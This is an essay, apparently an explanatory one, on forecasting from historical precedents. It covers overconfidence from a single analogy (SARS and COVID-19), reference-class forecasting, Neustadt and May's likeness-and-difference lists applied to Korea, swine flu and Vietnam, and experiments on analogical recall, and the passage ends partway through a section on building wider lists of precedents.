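# Structured analogies and other ways of weighing several precedents in forecasting

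## Why one fitting precedent can produce too much confidence

Forecasting by analogy means predicting how a new situation will turn out from how a similar one did. For example, a health ministry facing an unfamiliar virus looks at an earlier epidemic, and a company launching a product looks at the sales of an older one. People rely on this method most when they have too little data for a statistical model, which is also when they are least able to check it.

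Forecasters compare the situation they want to forecast, the *target case*, with a *precedent*, a past case whose outcome they know. This comparison is the *analogy*, and its *aptness* is how well the person making it thinks it fits. Whether the precedent's outcome will happen again is a separate question, but forecasters easily answer it by judging aptness instead.

### From match to forecast

The forecaster first matches the precedent to the target case, part by part, and then predicts the same outcome. In *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, Gentner and Markman (1997) explain that people line up two cases so that parts with the same role correspond, and then use what they know about the familiar case to fill gaps in the other. Their main example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who compared light with a power from the sun that he supposed pushes the planets around. Lamplight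 spreads out and weakens with distance, so Kepler inferred that the power does too. The same comparison led him to ask whether the power could be eclipsed, but he decided that it could not and concluded that power and light must be different things. Gentner and Markman call such inferences "only guesses", which people must check separately.

Because the target case's outcome has not happened yet, the best check available to a forecaster is to ask what caused the precedent's outcome and whether the same cause is present in the target case.

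Early forecasts about COVID-19 show why that question matters. In 2002–03 a new coronavirus, SARS, infected 8,098 people and killed 774 before health authorities contained it. When another new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, SARS was the obvious comparison because it belonged to the same family of viruses, had also emerged in China and caused a similar illness. On 3 February 2020 the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Coronavirus* (2020) drew partly on SARS to estimate when China would have the outbreak under control. The firm gave a 25% chance to the end of February, 50% to the end of March, 20% to the end of June, and 5% to no containment in 2020. In its central scenario it cut its forecast of Chinese growth from 5.9% to 5.4%, and it thought world growth might dip from 2.3% to below 2%. The firm was careful to warn that data were insufficient, and it expected more damage than SARS had done.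 Deloitte's *China economic outlook*, which appeared when the virus was already spreading fast in Italy, Iran and Korea, still described SARS as "clearly the most relevant benchmark".

By early March the virus had reached more than 70 countries. According to Business Recorder's *Coronavirus wipes out hopes for faster growth*, the International Monetary Fund had said less than two weeks before that the virus might reduce world growth by 0.1 percentage points. Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said this estimate assumed an outbreak largely contained within China. In April Ranasinghe (2020) reported a Reuters poll of more than 50 economists, who on average expected the world economy to shrink by 1.2%, though the most optimistic expected growth of 0.7%. None of this proves that the 5% was a bad estimate, since it concerned control inside China and unlikely things do happen. But the milder forecasts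 for the world depended on containment, which had worked for SARS and did not work for this virus.

*Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* attributes the containment of SARS mostly to finding and isolating cases and quarantining their close contacts. Those measures work well when people show symptoms before they infect anyone. A 2008 article, *Avian Influenza*, named this pattern as the major reason for the quick success against SARS and noted that influenza does not follow it. A June 2020 review, *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, puts the peak of infectiousness in SARS at 7–10 days after symptoms began. COVID-19 spread earlier in the illness. In *Contact Tracing Assessment of COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in Taiwan*, 852 contacts were first exposed six or more days after the patient's symptoms began, and none of them fell ill. The risk was highest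 around the time symptoms started, so isolating people once they were visibly sick came too late to prevent much of the spread.

SARS ended largely because of when infected people became infectious, not because of the features that made it an easy match for the new virus (the virus family, the country and the illness). In early February 2020, nobody had established that timing for the new virus. A forecaster could still have listed it as the open question, because the explanation for how SARS ended had been in print for twelve years. Gentner and Markman note that people notice overall resemblance far more easily than a shared pattern of relations, a habit that also affects which precedents come to mind. They add that a match in appearance alone is of little use for prediction. SARS resembled the new virus in more than appearance, which is partly why the precedent was persuasive.

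A single precedent also doesn't show how much outcomes vary. The Economist Intelligence Unit printed a table of earlier outbreaks beside its forecast, listing 774 deaths from SARS, 11,310 from the Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, one to four million from the Asian flu of the 1950s and 50–100 million from the influenza of 1918–19. Someone who looks only at the SARS row can't tell how much other epidemics differed from it. Nor can variance be estimated from a single case, because the formula for estimating it from a sample divides by the number of cases minus one, which is zero. A forecaster with only one precedent has to base any range on something else, most likely a feeling about how well the precedent matches.

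### Why a good match feels like good evidence

Feeling confident in a prediction is a poor guide to its accuracy. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1973) proposed in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people are confident in a prediction to the degree that the predicted outcome fits the information they have better than other outcomes do. Consistent information makes for a good fit, so it produces high confidence whether or not it predicts well.

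They tested this by asking people to predict students' college grades from pairs of aptitude tests, after telling them that every test predicted grades equally well. In one pair the two tests were highly correlated, so a student who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. In the other pair they were unrelated. People were more confident when predicting from the correlated pair, across the whole range of scores, although the unrelated pair allows better predictions.

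A test that mostly repeats another adds little to a prediction of grades. If each test has correlation r with grades and the two tests have correlation c with each other, together they account for 2r²/(1 + c) of the variation in grades. When r is 0.4, two uncorrelated tests account for 32% of the variation. If c is 0.8, the share falls to about 18%, even though the scores agree more often and the evidence looks clearer.

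Similarities between a precedent and a target case often overlap in the same way. If two viruses belong to the same family, we would already expect them to cause similar illnesses, so a forecaster who treats these as two separate points of agreement counts much the same evidence twice. The experiment used test scores, not historical cases, but extending its result to precedents seems fair because the proposed mechanism, that people are more confident when the fit is better, does not depend on what they are matching.

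Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting confidence the *illusion of validity* and noted that it often persists even when people know about it. For example, officers on an Israeli army selection board knew from research that their assessments of candidates correlated only weakly with later results, at about 0.2 to 0.4. Yet the final officer school grades they predicted in over 200 cases were spread almost exactly as widely as the real ones, except that they predicted too few failures. Because their assessments were such weak predictors, they should have kept their predictions much closer to the average.

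Studies of reading also offer some direct evidence that analogies make people feel they understand more than they do. In the first of two experiments in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025), 61 students read 37 short statements about geology. Half the students saw versions with an everyday comparison added, such as magma rising through rock like oil above vinegar. They rated their likely understanding at 3.45 out of 5, against 2.96 for those who saw no comparisons. In the second experiment, 54 other students read full texts of about 1,000 words, and the analogies changed neither their predicted scores nor, overall, their actual scores. Both groups overestimated their scores, by 1.19 questions out of 5 on average. However, *Effects of instructional analogies*, a project summary by Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, reports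 that simple analogies did inflate judgements for texts of that length, so the findings on longer texts conflict. *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018) found that when texts included analogies, readers who judged their understanding by surface cues were poor at telling which texts they had understood best. These studies make it plausible that people can mistake a familiar comparison for knowledge, especially at a quick first look, but they do not measure how much a precedent inflates confidence in a forecast.

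### Accuracy and calibration

*Accuracy* is how close forecasts come to what happens. If a forecast says growth will be 5% and it turns out to be 3%, the forecast is off by two percentage points. For yes-or-no predictions, accuracy can be the share that come true.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 claims they make with 80% confidence come true. *Overconfidence* is confidence higher than accuracy warrants, as when only 60 of 100 such claims come true.

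When forecasting a quantity, people can express their confidence as a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. If someone gives 100 intervals at 90%, about 90 should contain the true value. If only 50 do, the intervals are too narrow, which is also a form of overconfidence.

A method can improve accuracy without reducing overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and gets 60 right. With a better method, the same forecaster gets 70 right but trusts the method more and states 90% confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy stays at 20 points. Similarly, if forecasters halve their typical error but also halve the width of their prediction intervals, the true value falls outside the intervals just as often as before.

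A forecaster can also become less overconfident without becoming more accurate. With no new information, the original forecaster could lower their confidence from 80% to 60%, get the same 60 predictions right, and no longer be overconfident. An experiment that counts only correct forecasts therefore cannot show that a procedure corrects overconfidence. Scoring rules, which compare stated probabilities with outcomes, combine accuracy and calibration in one number.

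### The inside and the outside view

Collecting many past cases instead of looking for the best match can give both a better forecast and a more realistic range. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They called this the *inside view*, which means forecasting from the plans and details of the case at hand. The *outside view* means forecasting from the outcomes of a *reference class*, a set of past cases of the same kind.

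The standard illustration is Kahneman's 1970s project to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that the team's private estimates of the time still needed ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. An outside view would have used the record of this reference class as the forecast. Fox rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, and the book took eight more years to complete.

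Fox had known about those teams all along, but he didn't use that knowledge in his forecast until somebody asked about it, and his first estimate was in line with everyone else's. Kahneman also warns that the accuracy of the outside-view forecast was surely a fluke and is not evidence for the outside view.

Forecasting from a single precedent is closer to the inside view than to the outside view, because the forecaster picks the precedent for its fit with the details of the target case and leaves out other past cases. It can look like an outside view because it also draws on the past.

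A full class of comparable cases shows how widely outcomes vary, which a single precedent cannot do, however well it fits. In *The outside view*, Collins reproduces an example that Lovallo and Kahneman published in 2003, about a studio forecasting a film's ticket sales. Comparable films sold an average of 40 million dollars' worth of tickets, but 10% sold less than 2 million and 5% sold more than 120 million. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the new film can therefore give an 85% prediction interval of 2 to 120 million dollars.

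The same example shows how to use knowledge of the particular film. Suppose the studio's intuitive estimate is 95 million, average sales are 40 million, and such estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with actual sales. The estimate should move towards the average, and it should move further when the correlation is weaker. If intuitive estimates vary about as much as actual sales do, the usual formula multiplies the gap between the estimate and the average by the correlation, then adds the result to the average. This gives 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40), or 73 million. (The published example gets 62 million because it subtracts 0.6 of the gap from the intuitive estimate instead of adding it to the average. With that method, a perfect correlation would move the estimate all the way to the average.) Predicting the same outcome as a precedent's, with no adjustment, amounts to assuming a correlation of 1.

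Choosing a reference class again requires deciding which similarities matter. Lovallo and Kahneman imagine a manager planning a chemical plant that will make olefins by a new process. Plants of any kind that used a new process may be a better guide than existing olefin plants, the class that first comes to mind, because the newness of the technology may affect the result more than the product does. The outside view therefore still needs a judgement about causes, and a badly chosen class can mislead even if it contains many cases.

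Many target cases have no large class of similar cases, only a few precedents that each fit in part. Three procedures try to make forecasts from such precedents more disciplined, each at a different stage. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who wrote about how officials use history, have people list the likenesses and differences between the precedent and the target case before drawing any lesson. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong's method of *structured analogies* adds steps between the match and the forecast. Experts list precedents, rate their similarity to the target and match their outcomes to the target's possible outcomes, and an administrator then derives the forecast. The instruction to *consider the opposite* applies after a judgement has formed, when forecasters ask how it might be wrong, or what they would think if the evidence had pointed the other way.

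## Listing likenesses and differences: Neustadt and May's procedure

Neustadt was a political scientist who had advised three American presidents, and May was a historian. They taught a Harvard course on the uses of history for mid-career legislators, ambassadors and military officers. According to The New York Review of Books, they found that their students knew surprisingly little history but constantly used historical analogies to support decisions they already thought right. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, quotes an earlier complaint by May that policymakers who turn to analogy "tend to seize upon the first that comes to mind" and don't test whether it fits.

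In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the book that grew out of the course, Neustadt and May described a routine for slowing this down. Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, quotes their modest hope that such practices "could at least protect against common mistakes".

### The steps in order

Officials first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming, before anyone discusses the past. In early February 2020, for example, anyone comparing COVID-19 with SARS would have listed the timing of infectiousness as unclear.

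Next, they write down the precedents that people in the room have in mind. Some are hard to spot because nobody states them as comparisons. When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, his team believed that a president can get almost anything done in the first 100 days. Neustadt and May considered this rule an unstated analogy, according to a reader's summary of their book, *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015). By relying on the rule, Carter's team assumed that his popularity had swept allies into Congress, but they never checked whether it had.

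For each precedent, they then list likenesses to the present in one column and differences in another. May's rule of thumb was that anyone who can't list three of each should consult a historian.

They ask what the precedent suggests only after listing the likenesses and differences. The order matters because someone who starts from the lesson can easily choose likenesses to fit it. Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* adapts the procedure for companies, adding a separate column for implications and repeating the exercise for several precedents.

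Neustadt and May recommended studying the history of the issue itself as well as similar cases elsewhere. They borrowed a habit from Avram Goldberg, the head of a grocery chain, who asked managers to tell him the story instead of asking what the problem was. Officials draw a timeline back to the earliest date that seems relevant, then ask a reporter's questions about it: when, where, what, who, how and why.

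A dispute in 1979 shows the kind of mistake the procedure can catch. American officials learned that a Soviet brigade was in Cuba and assumed that it had arrived recently. Nobody had asked when it arrived, and it had almost certainly been there since 1962. A leading senator demanded its withdrawal, and support for SALT II, an arms control treaty then before the Senate, dwindled as the argument went on.

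The remaining checks test presumptions. Officials ask each other what odds they would give if they had to bet, and what new information would change their minds. Neustadt and May called the second "Alexander's question", after a doctor who asked it in vain during the swine flu scare of 1976.

### Korea in 1950 and the 1930s

When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, President Harry Truman thought of the decade before the Second World War. The Good Men Project lists three events he recalled: Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931–32, Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. None of his advisers questioned whether these cases applied. If they had made the lists, the result might have looked like this:

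| Point of comparison | The 1930s | Korea in 1950 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | Japan, Italy and Germany sent troops into weaker neighbours | North Korea sent troops into the South | Likeness |
| What follows if nobody resists | More conquests | Truman expected communist leaders to attack other countries | Likeness, but only presumed |
| The attacker | Three governments with aims of their own | One government, which Truman took to be acting for communism as a whole | Difference |
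| The border | Between separate countries | A line drawn across one country in 1945 | Difference |
| The international response | The League of Nations failed to repel the attackers | The United Nations backed a military response | Difference |
| What resistance would have to achieve | Drive the attacker out and restore the border | The same in June, but by October Truman wanted to take the North as well | Likeness at first, then a difference |

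Neustadt and May supported Truman's decision to defend the South. Their criticism concerns the last row. In the 1930s, the League failed to expel the invaders and restore the previous state of affairs. Even if the precedent fitted perfectly, it supported stopping at the old border.

Truman sent the troops on into North Korea. China had warned that it would fight if this happened, and it entered the war and drove them back. The fighting lasted until 1953. The New York Review suggests that if Truman had had the lists in front of him, he might have limited himself to restoring the border between North and South Korea.

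The issue's history supported the same conclusion. In 1949 the National Security Council, chaired by Truman, had endorsed military advice that Korea had little strategic value and that using American force there would be unwise. A timeline would have included that decision and led someone to ask what had changed. If the only change was that the North had invaded, undoing the invasion was the natural aim.

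The lists could have shown Truman that the 1930s gave no support for going further, but it is less certain that he would have acted on this. His opponents were accusing him of having lost China to the communists, and a victory in the North would have answered them. The case also suggests that officials need to redo the comparison whenever the decision changes. The 1930s were a precedent for resisting an invasion, which was the question in June, but not for conquering a country, which was the question by October.

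### Swine flu in 1976 and the pandemic of 1918

In early 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught an influenza virus related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In response, the government planned to vaccinate almost the whole American population. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme that December, after the vaccine had been linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair*, a report that Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg wrote for the next administration's health secretary. Neustadt and May later used the case in their own book.

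A comparison made in March 1976, with the facts in that report, could have read as follows:

| Point of comparison | 1918 | March 1976 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virus | Killed about 450,000 Americans | A related strain | Likeness |
| Young adults | Died at unusually high rates | Probably had no immunity, like nearly everyone under 50 | Likeness |
| Spread | Worldwide | From person to person at Fort Dix, with no known spread beyond it | Difference that lowers the risk |
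| Severity | Extremely deadly | One death among about a dozen known cases, but related viruses were mild when last seen in the 1920s | Unclear |
| Treatment | No antibiotics | Antibiotics, which would hold down the death rate | Difference that lowers the risk |
| Travel | By ship and rail | By air | Difference that raises the risk |
| Vaccine | None that worked | Manufacturers could make one before the next flu season | Difference that makes action possible |

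The experts knew most of this. In the chapter *Sencer Decides*, Neustadt and Fineberg reconstruct the 10 March meeting of the government's vaccine advisers. None of them expected a literal repeat of 1918. Most put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they kept those numbers to themselves.

The differences disappeared as the advice moved up through the government. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu in a memorandum that gave the 1918 death toll among its opening facts. On 15 March an official summarised the problem at the health secretary's staff meeting, and people there began telling stories about 1918. Later that morning the secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans. *Cooper Endorses*, the chapter on these events, points out that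 Mathews had turned a possibility into a certainty and treated spread as if it meant severity.

Estimating spread and severity separately makes a large difference to the forecast. The chance of another 1918 is the chance that the virus spreads multiplied by the chance that it is severe if it does. Neustadt and Fineberg note that some experts may have had the same low figure in mind for both. If both chances are 2%, the result is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500, compared with 1 in 25 if both are 20%.

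The most important difference for the decision was that the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix. Sencer had set a single two-week deadline for deciding both whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. Only the decision to manufacture was that urgent, because the producers had to secure their supply of eggs. At the 10 March meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

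In their chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer could have made mass immunisation depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. No second outbreak came, so under that rule the government would have made the vaccine and stored it.

Sencer's staff had considered stockpiling the vaccine and rejected it. Immunity takes two weeks to develop after vaccination, but infected people fall ill within days, and air travel could carry the virus across the country before the injections took effect. This was a serious argument, since air travel was a real difference from 1918. Sceptical state officials later said they could have planned and completed vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak, which might have been too slow if Sencer's staff were right.

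### What the lists leave open

Making the lists would not have settled that disagreement. Alexander could point to the lack of spread and Sencer to air travel, and both belonged in the column of differences. To decide which difference mattered more, officials had to judge how influenza spreads, but the experts had good records of only three pandemics (1918, 1957 and 1968). Neustadt and May give no rule for deciding which differences matter, and they acknowledge throughout that their methods are no substitute for judgement.

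Counting entries would be a poor substitute for such a rule. In the swine flu table, the first two likenesses partly share a cause. People under 50 lacked immunity because viruses related to the 1918 strain had stopped circulating among humans before this group could be exposed to them. Counting the related virus and the missing immunity as two separate points for 1918 is like relying on Kahneman and Tversky's correlated tests. One difference can also outweigh many likenesses if it removes the cause of the precedent's outcome.

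The lists also don't show how much weight each precedent should get. Someone who compares the Fort Dix virus with the viruses of 1918, 1957 and 1968 ends up with three pairs of columns and no way to combine them. Green and Armstrong's similarity ratings are an attempt to solve this problem.

The lists also do not produce a probability. Neustadt and May advise asking experts for odds, which helps, but the odds come from the experts' judgement, and the experts may refuse to give them. When Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was, an official answered "Unknown". Mathews took that to mean more than zero and decided that the government had to act. Sencer and the assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, were proud that they had never put a number on the risk, because they thought it unprofessional to give figures they could not call scientific.

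When experts refuse to give odds, officials can't tell how many deaths to expect. If a severe pandemic would have killed a million people, as Mathews wrote, a 1 in 2,500 chance of one meant 400 expected deaths, and a 1 in 25 chance meant 40,000. Officials had reason to care which was closer, because the programme they were considering would cost 134 million dollars and inject some 200 million people. Recorded odds are also needed to check afterwards whether the experts were well calibrated.

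Neustadt and Fineberg thought doctors would keep resisting numbers and proposed Alexander's question as the nearest substitute. An expert who won't say "5%" may still agree that two more months without a new case would be a reason to stop. Others then learn what the forecast depends on, though not how confident the expert is.

### Evidence for the advice

Almost all the support for the procedure comes from case studies, which Neustadt and May chose knowing how each had ended. According to Garzon's summary of her 1987 review, the political scientist Margaret Wyszomirski thought the cases were well chosen but objected that the book never compares them systematically.

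A fair comparison would need decisions made with careful lists and decisions made without them, with good and bad outcomes in each group. The book mostly pairs careful thinking with success, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and careless thinking with failure, but it includes exceptions. Truman, for example, decided to defend South Korea without examining his analogy, and Neustadt and May approved of the decision.

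Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the difference that mattered. The lack of spread beyond Fort Dix stands out now because the virus did not return. If it had swept the country that winter, people would point to air travel in the same table instead. An event with a 2% to 20% chance usually doesn't happen, so its absence is weak evidence that preparing for it was a mistake.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who make these lists forecast better, or with better calibrated confidence, than people who don't. In a survey about which of the course's methods were useful, former students' favourite was tracing an organisation's history to understand how it behaves, rather than making these lists. A method's popularity is weak evidence of its accuracy in any case.

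The nearest experiments concern persuasion. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three studies with a total of 4,444 participants and found that Americans have more confidence in a leader's foreign policy decision when the leader appeals to a historical analogy. This gives leaders a reason to use analogies whether or not the analogies produce good forecasts. The finding does not show whether listing differences would correct the effect.

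The lists may even make some people more confident. People tend to look for similarities between two cases, so a person who likes a precedent may list likenesses quickly, struggle to list differences and conclude that the fit is excellent. May's rule of three differences offers some protection, though three trivial differences would satisfy it.

### Lists written to defend a decision

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam, where France had lost a war in 1954. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent him a nine-page memorandum on whether the French defeat was a useful analogy. Bundy found almost no likenesses and many differences. France had fought to keep a colony and had opposed reform, while the United States was supporting an independent country and favoured reform. France had half a million troops in a major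 war, while the United States had made only a small commitment to fighting guerrillas. The war had been unpopular in France, whereas American voters had just returned Johnson to office by a huge margin.

Bundy had done much of what Neustadt and May would later recommend, and it did not help. They thought he was arguing for a policy when he should have been analysing it. One sign is that he chose France in 1954 for his comparison. France was close to defeat by then, so almost any country entering a war would have looked different from it. A comparison with France in 1950 or 1951, before its heavy losses, would have shown more likenesses.

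Other precedents could be read in opposite ways. Johnson's lesson from Korea was to be firm and not to fear using force. George Ball, an undersecretary of state who opposed the escalation, concluded from the same war that the United States should not fight a long, limited war.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied these decisions in *Analogies at War* (1992) and argued that leaders tend to keep a favoured precedent even after colleagues have shown them where it fails. Mumford's summary of Khong's framework suggests one reason. Leaders use an analogy to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a course of action, and then to assess that action's chances of success, morality and dangers. An objection usually addresses only one or two of these uses. Even if Ball showed that Vietnam was a different kind of war from Korea, Johnson could still believe that the stakes were the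 same. American Foreign Relations' *The Munich Analogy* describes how Truman also kept his precedent through bad news, citing the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler during the Korean War to persuade Americans that troops had to stay.

The leaders Khong describes rely on the precedent when they decide. Mumford is more concerned with leaders who decide first and look for a precedent afterwards. In 2007, for example, President George W. Bush used the Vietnam comparison, which usually supported leaving Iraq, to argue for staying. Mumford believes that this ideological use of history has grown since the attacks of September 2001. Prominent examples can't establish a trend, but they are a problem for any procedure designed for users who want a better forecast.

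Students have the habit too. A teacher at Georgetown University, writing for AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, described student papers on the civil war in Syria. The students all favoured military involvement. One cited NATO's intervention in Kosovo as a precedent, and another raised Iraq and Afghanistan only to dismiss them. It seemed to the teacher that they had picked the analogy to suit the position.

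Even so, there is a good argument for writing the lists down. A written list commits its author to claims about which differences matter, and other people can then dispute those claims one at a time. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* (2025) gives the example of people who compare concessions to Russia over Ukraine with the Munich agreement. Saying that the two situations are alike is easy, but it is much harder to defend the implied claim that the differences don't matter, including the fact that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons.

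Bundy's memorandum can be examined in the same way. One difference he listed was the low American commitment, but sending the troops Johnson was considering would shrink that difference. Another was public support for the government, which could fade as it had in France. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey had already warned Johnson in February 1965 that political opposition would mount steadily if the United States became more deeply involved in the war. Johnson's circle thought Humphrey a poor team player, and few of them listened to him.

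## Finding precedents beyond the first that comes to mind

Neustadt and May's lists are only useful for testing a precedent that somebody has already thought of. Officials who heard about the Fort Dix virus thought of 1918, because people tell stories about such a deadly pandemic. They tell hardly any about a flu virus that infects a few people and then disappears, although such a virus may be the better precedent.

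### Recalling a match and judging one

People are much better at judging how well two cases match than at recalling the case that would match best. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) showed this in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, in an experiment with 30 MIT students. The students read 32 short stories, and about a week later they read 18 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind.

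In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots featherless arrows at a hawk and misses. The hawk realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In one of the new stories, which had a similar plot but different characters, a country under attack offers to sell its neighbour the computers that the neighbour wants, and the neighbour promises to stop attacking. In another, which had similar characters but a different plot, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers so that he will leave eagles alone, and he later shoots her with a bolt fitted with her feathers.

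Students recalled the original story 78% of the time when the characters were similar, but 44% of the time when the plot was similar. They then rated how well someone could infer one story from the other, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave higher ratings to stories with similar plots (4.40 on average) than to stories with similar characters (2.80).

The instructions in that experiment warned students against superficial resemblances, which may have influenced the ratings. In a second experiment, other people rated the stories without this warning, and the averages were much the same (2.70 and 4.16). The difference in recall was larger, with 53% for similar characters and 12% for similar plots.

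The rating task was close to forecasting because, under the new instructions, students judged whether someone who knew the first story and the beginning of the second could predict the rest. By the students' own ratings, the stories they recalled most easily were poor guides to what would happen. A forecaster who read the start of the eagle's story and remembered the hawk would expect the gift of feathers to keep the eagle safe.

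Forbus, Gentner and Law built a computer model of how this could happen. It first makes a quick, rough comparison between the new situation and everything in memory, ignoring how the parts of each case relate. It then carefully compares the structure of the few cases that pass this filter. A precedent with the right causes but unfamiliar actors and places can therefore drop out before anyone judges it.

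Relying on surface features is often reasonable, because many cases that look alike also work alike. Two coronaviruses, for example, have more in common than a coronavirus and a bacterium. But this fails when the feature that determines the outcome is hard to see, as the timing of infectiousness of COVID-19 was in early 2020.

### Experts' own analogies

Studies of people at work are more encouraging. *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting* (Kretz and Krawczyk, 2014) found 97 analogies in about seven hours of discussion in an economics reading group. Roughly three quarters of those attending were graduate students and the rest were faculty. Of the 88 analogies that both coders classified the same way, 78% compared things with no obvious surface features in common. The paper also cites earlier studies of biology laboratories and political debate, where more than half of the analogies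 had no apparent surface similarity.

Even people with little experience can draw analogies based on relations rather than surface features. Bearman, Ball and Ormerod, in *The Structure and Function of Spontaneous Analogising in Domain-Based Problem Solving*, compared 32 undergraduates with 32 management academics as they worked on business cases in small groups. Both the students and the academics produced more analogies based on relations than on surface features, and they differed little from each other.

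Blanchette and Dunbar (2000), in *How analogies are generated*, ran three experiments to find out why laboratory and field results conflict. One likely reason is that most laboratory studies require people to notice that a new problem resembles something the experimenter gave them earlier, whereas people in the field choose an analogy from everything they know. When Blanchette and Dunbar asked people without political expertise for their own analogies to a political issue, the participants readily drew on distant subjects that worked in a similar way.

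This is encouraging for forecasters, but the field studies count the analogies people said aloud, so they can't show which useful cases nobody recalled. Speakers may also have thought of surface matches and discarded them before speaking. The counts also depend on the coding rules. Kretz and Krawczyk excluded comparisons based only on literal similarity, and Bearman and colleagues counted an analogy as relational even if it also shared surface features.

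Another difference is that the economists mostly used analogies to explain things. Their most common purposes were to give an example (35%) and to create a mental picture (25%). Someone explaining an idea already knows how it works and can look for a case that works the same way. A forecaster often doesn't know yet which causes will matter in the target case, so it is harder to know what to look for.

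### What comparing two precedents adds

Comparing two precedents can help, because whatever they have in common stands out more clearly than in either one alone. The classic experiments use a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also damage the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10% of people find it unaided.

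In experiments by Gick and Holyoak, about 30% of people solved a puzzle after reading a story with a similar solution, in which a general captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. With a hint that the story might be relevant, about 75% did. Many people therefore remembered the story well enough to use it but didn't think of it without the hint.

Gick and Holyoak (1983) then gave people a second story, about a fire chief who had a circle of firefighters throw their buckets of water at a blaze all at once. People who described how the two stories were alike solved the puzzle more often than those who had read only one, even without a hint. Those who described the shared principle best were the most likely to solve it.

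Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether comparing two stories helped more than just reading them. Without a hint, 47% of the students who compared the stories solved the puzzle, against 16% of those who only read them. Each group had only 19 people. After everyone had received a hint, 68% of the first group and 74% of the second had solved it, so comparing seems to have helped students notice that the stories were relevant, not apply the solution.

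In a second experiment, students spent about half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before seeing the puzzle, and the benefit of comparing stories almost disappeared. Without a hint, 11% of those who had compared stories solved the puzzle, against 10% of those who hadn't. Catrambone and Holyoak later obtained better results even after a week, but only by using three stories, asking detailed questions about the principle and rewording the puzzle to emphasise what it shared with the stories. A forecaster should therefore compare precedents while working on the target case, rather than rely on earlier training.

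Researchers have found similar effects in business training. Thompson, Gentner and Loewenstein (2000) reported that management students who compared two negotiation cases were nearly three times as likely to use the underlying principle in a face-to-face negotiation as students who studied the cases separately. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003), in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, found that teams that studied the two cases separately did no better than teams with no training.

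The most useful result for finding precedents comes from *Reviving Inert Knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009), which tested whether comparing cases now helps people recall events from years ago. In the study, 124 management consultants, with about 15 years of work experience on average, read about two negotiations in which the parties disagreed about the future and agreed to a contract whose terms depended on what happened. Half compared the two cases, and the others described each one separately. Everyone then had to think of another example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience.

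Of the 64 consultants who had compared the cases, 35 (55%) came up with an example that fully matched the principle, compared with 21 of the other 60 (35%). In two further experiments on people's own memories, the figures were 14 of 19 with the comparison and 5 of 17 without it, then 18 of 36 with it and 10 of 64 without. The consultants already had these examples in memory, and comparing the cases gave them a better description to search with.

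All these studies measured whether people recalled a principle or transferred it to a new problem. None collected forecasts or measured confidence. The experimenters had also picked pairs of cases that shared the principle they wanted to teach. Forecasters have to choose their own pairs, and if they compare two cases that share an unimportant feature, they may go on to find many more cases with that feature.

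A forecaster can reduce that risk by comparing precedents that began alike and ended differently. For example, SARS and the influenza of 1918 were both caused by new respiratory viruses, but health authorities contained only SARS. The timing of infectiousness helps explain the difference, and the forecaster can then use it to look for other precedents.

### Building a wider list

The first person to suggest a precedent can narrow everyone else's search. People may choose analogies simply because they are recent or easy to recall, as Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) note in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, citing *Providing support for the use of analogies in demand forecasting tasks* (Lee, Goodwin and colleagues, 2007). The 2013 paper also cites evidence that the first analogy people choose can keep dominating their judgement after they have seen better ones.

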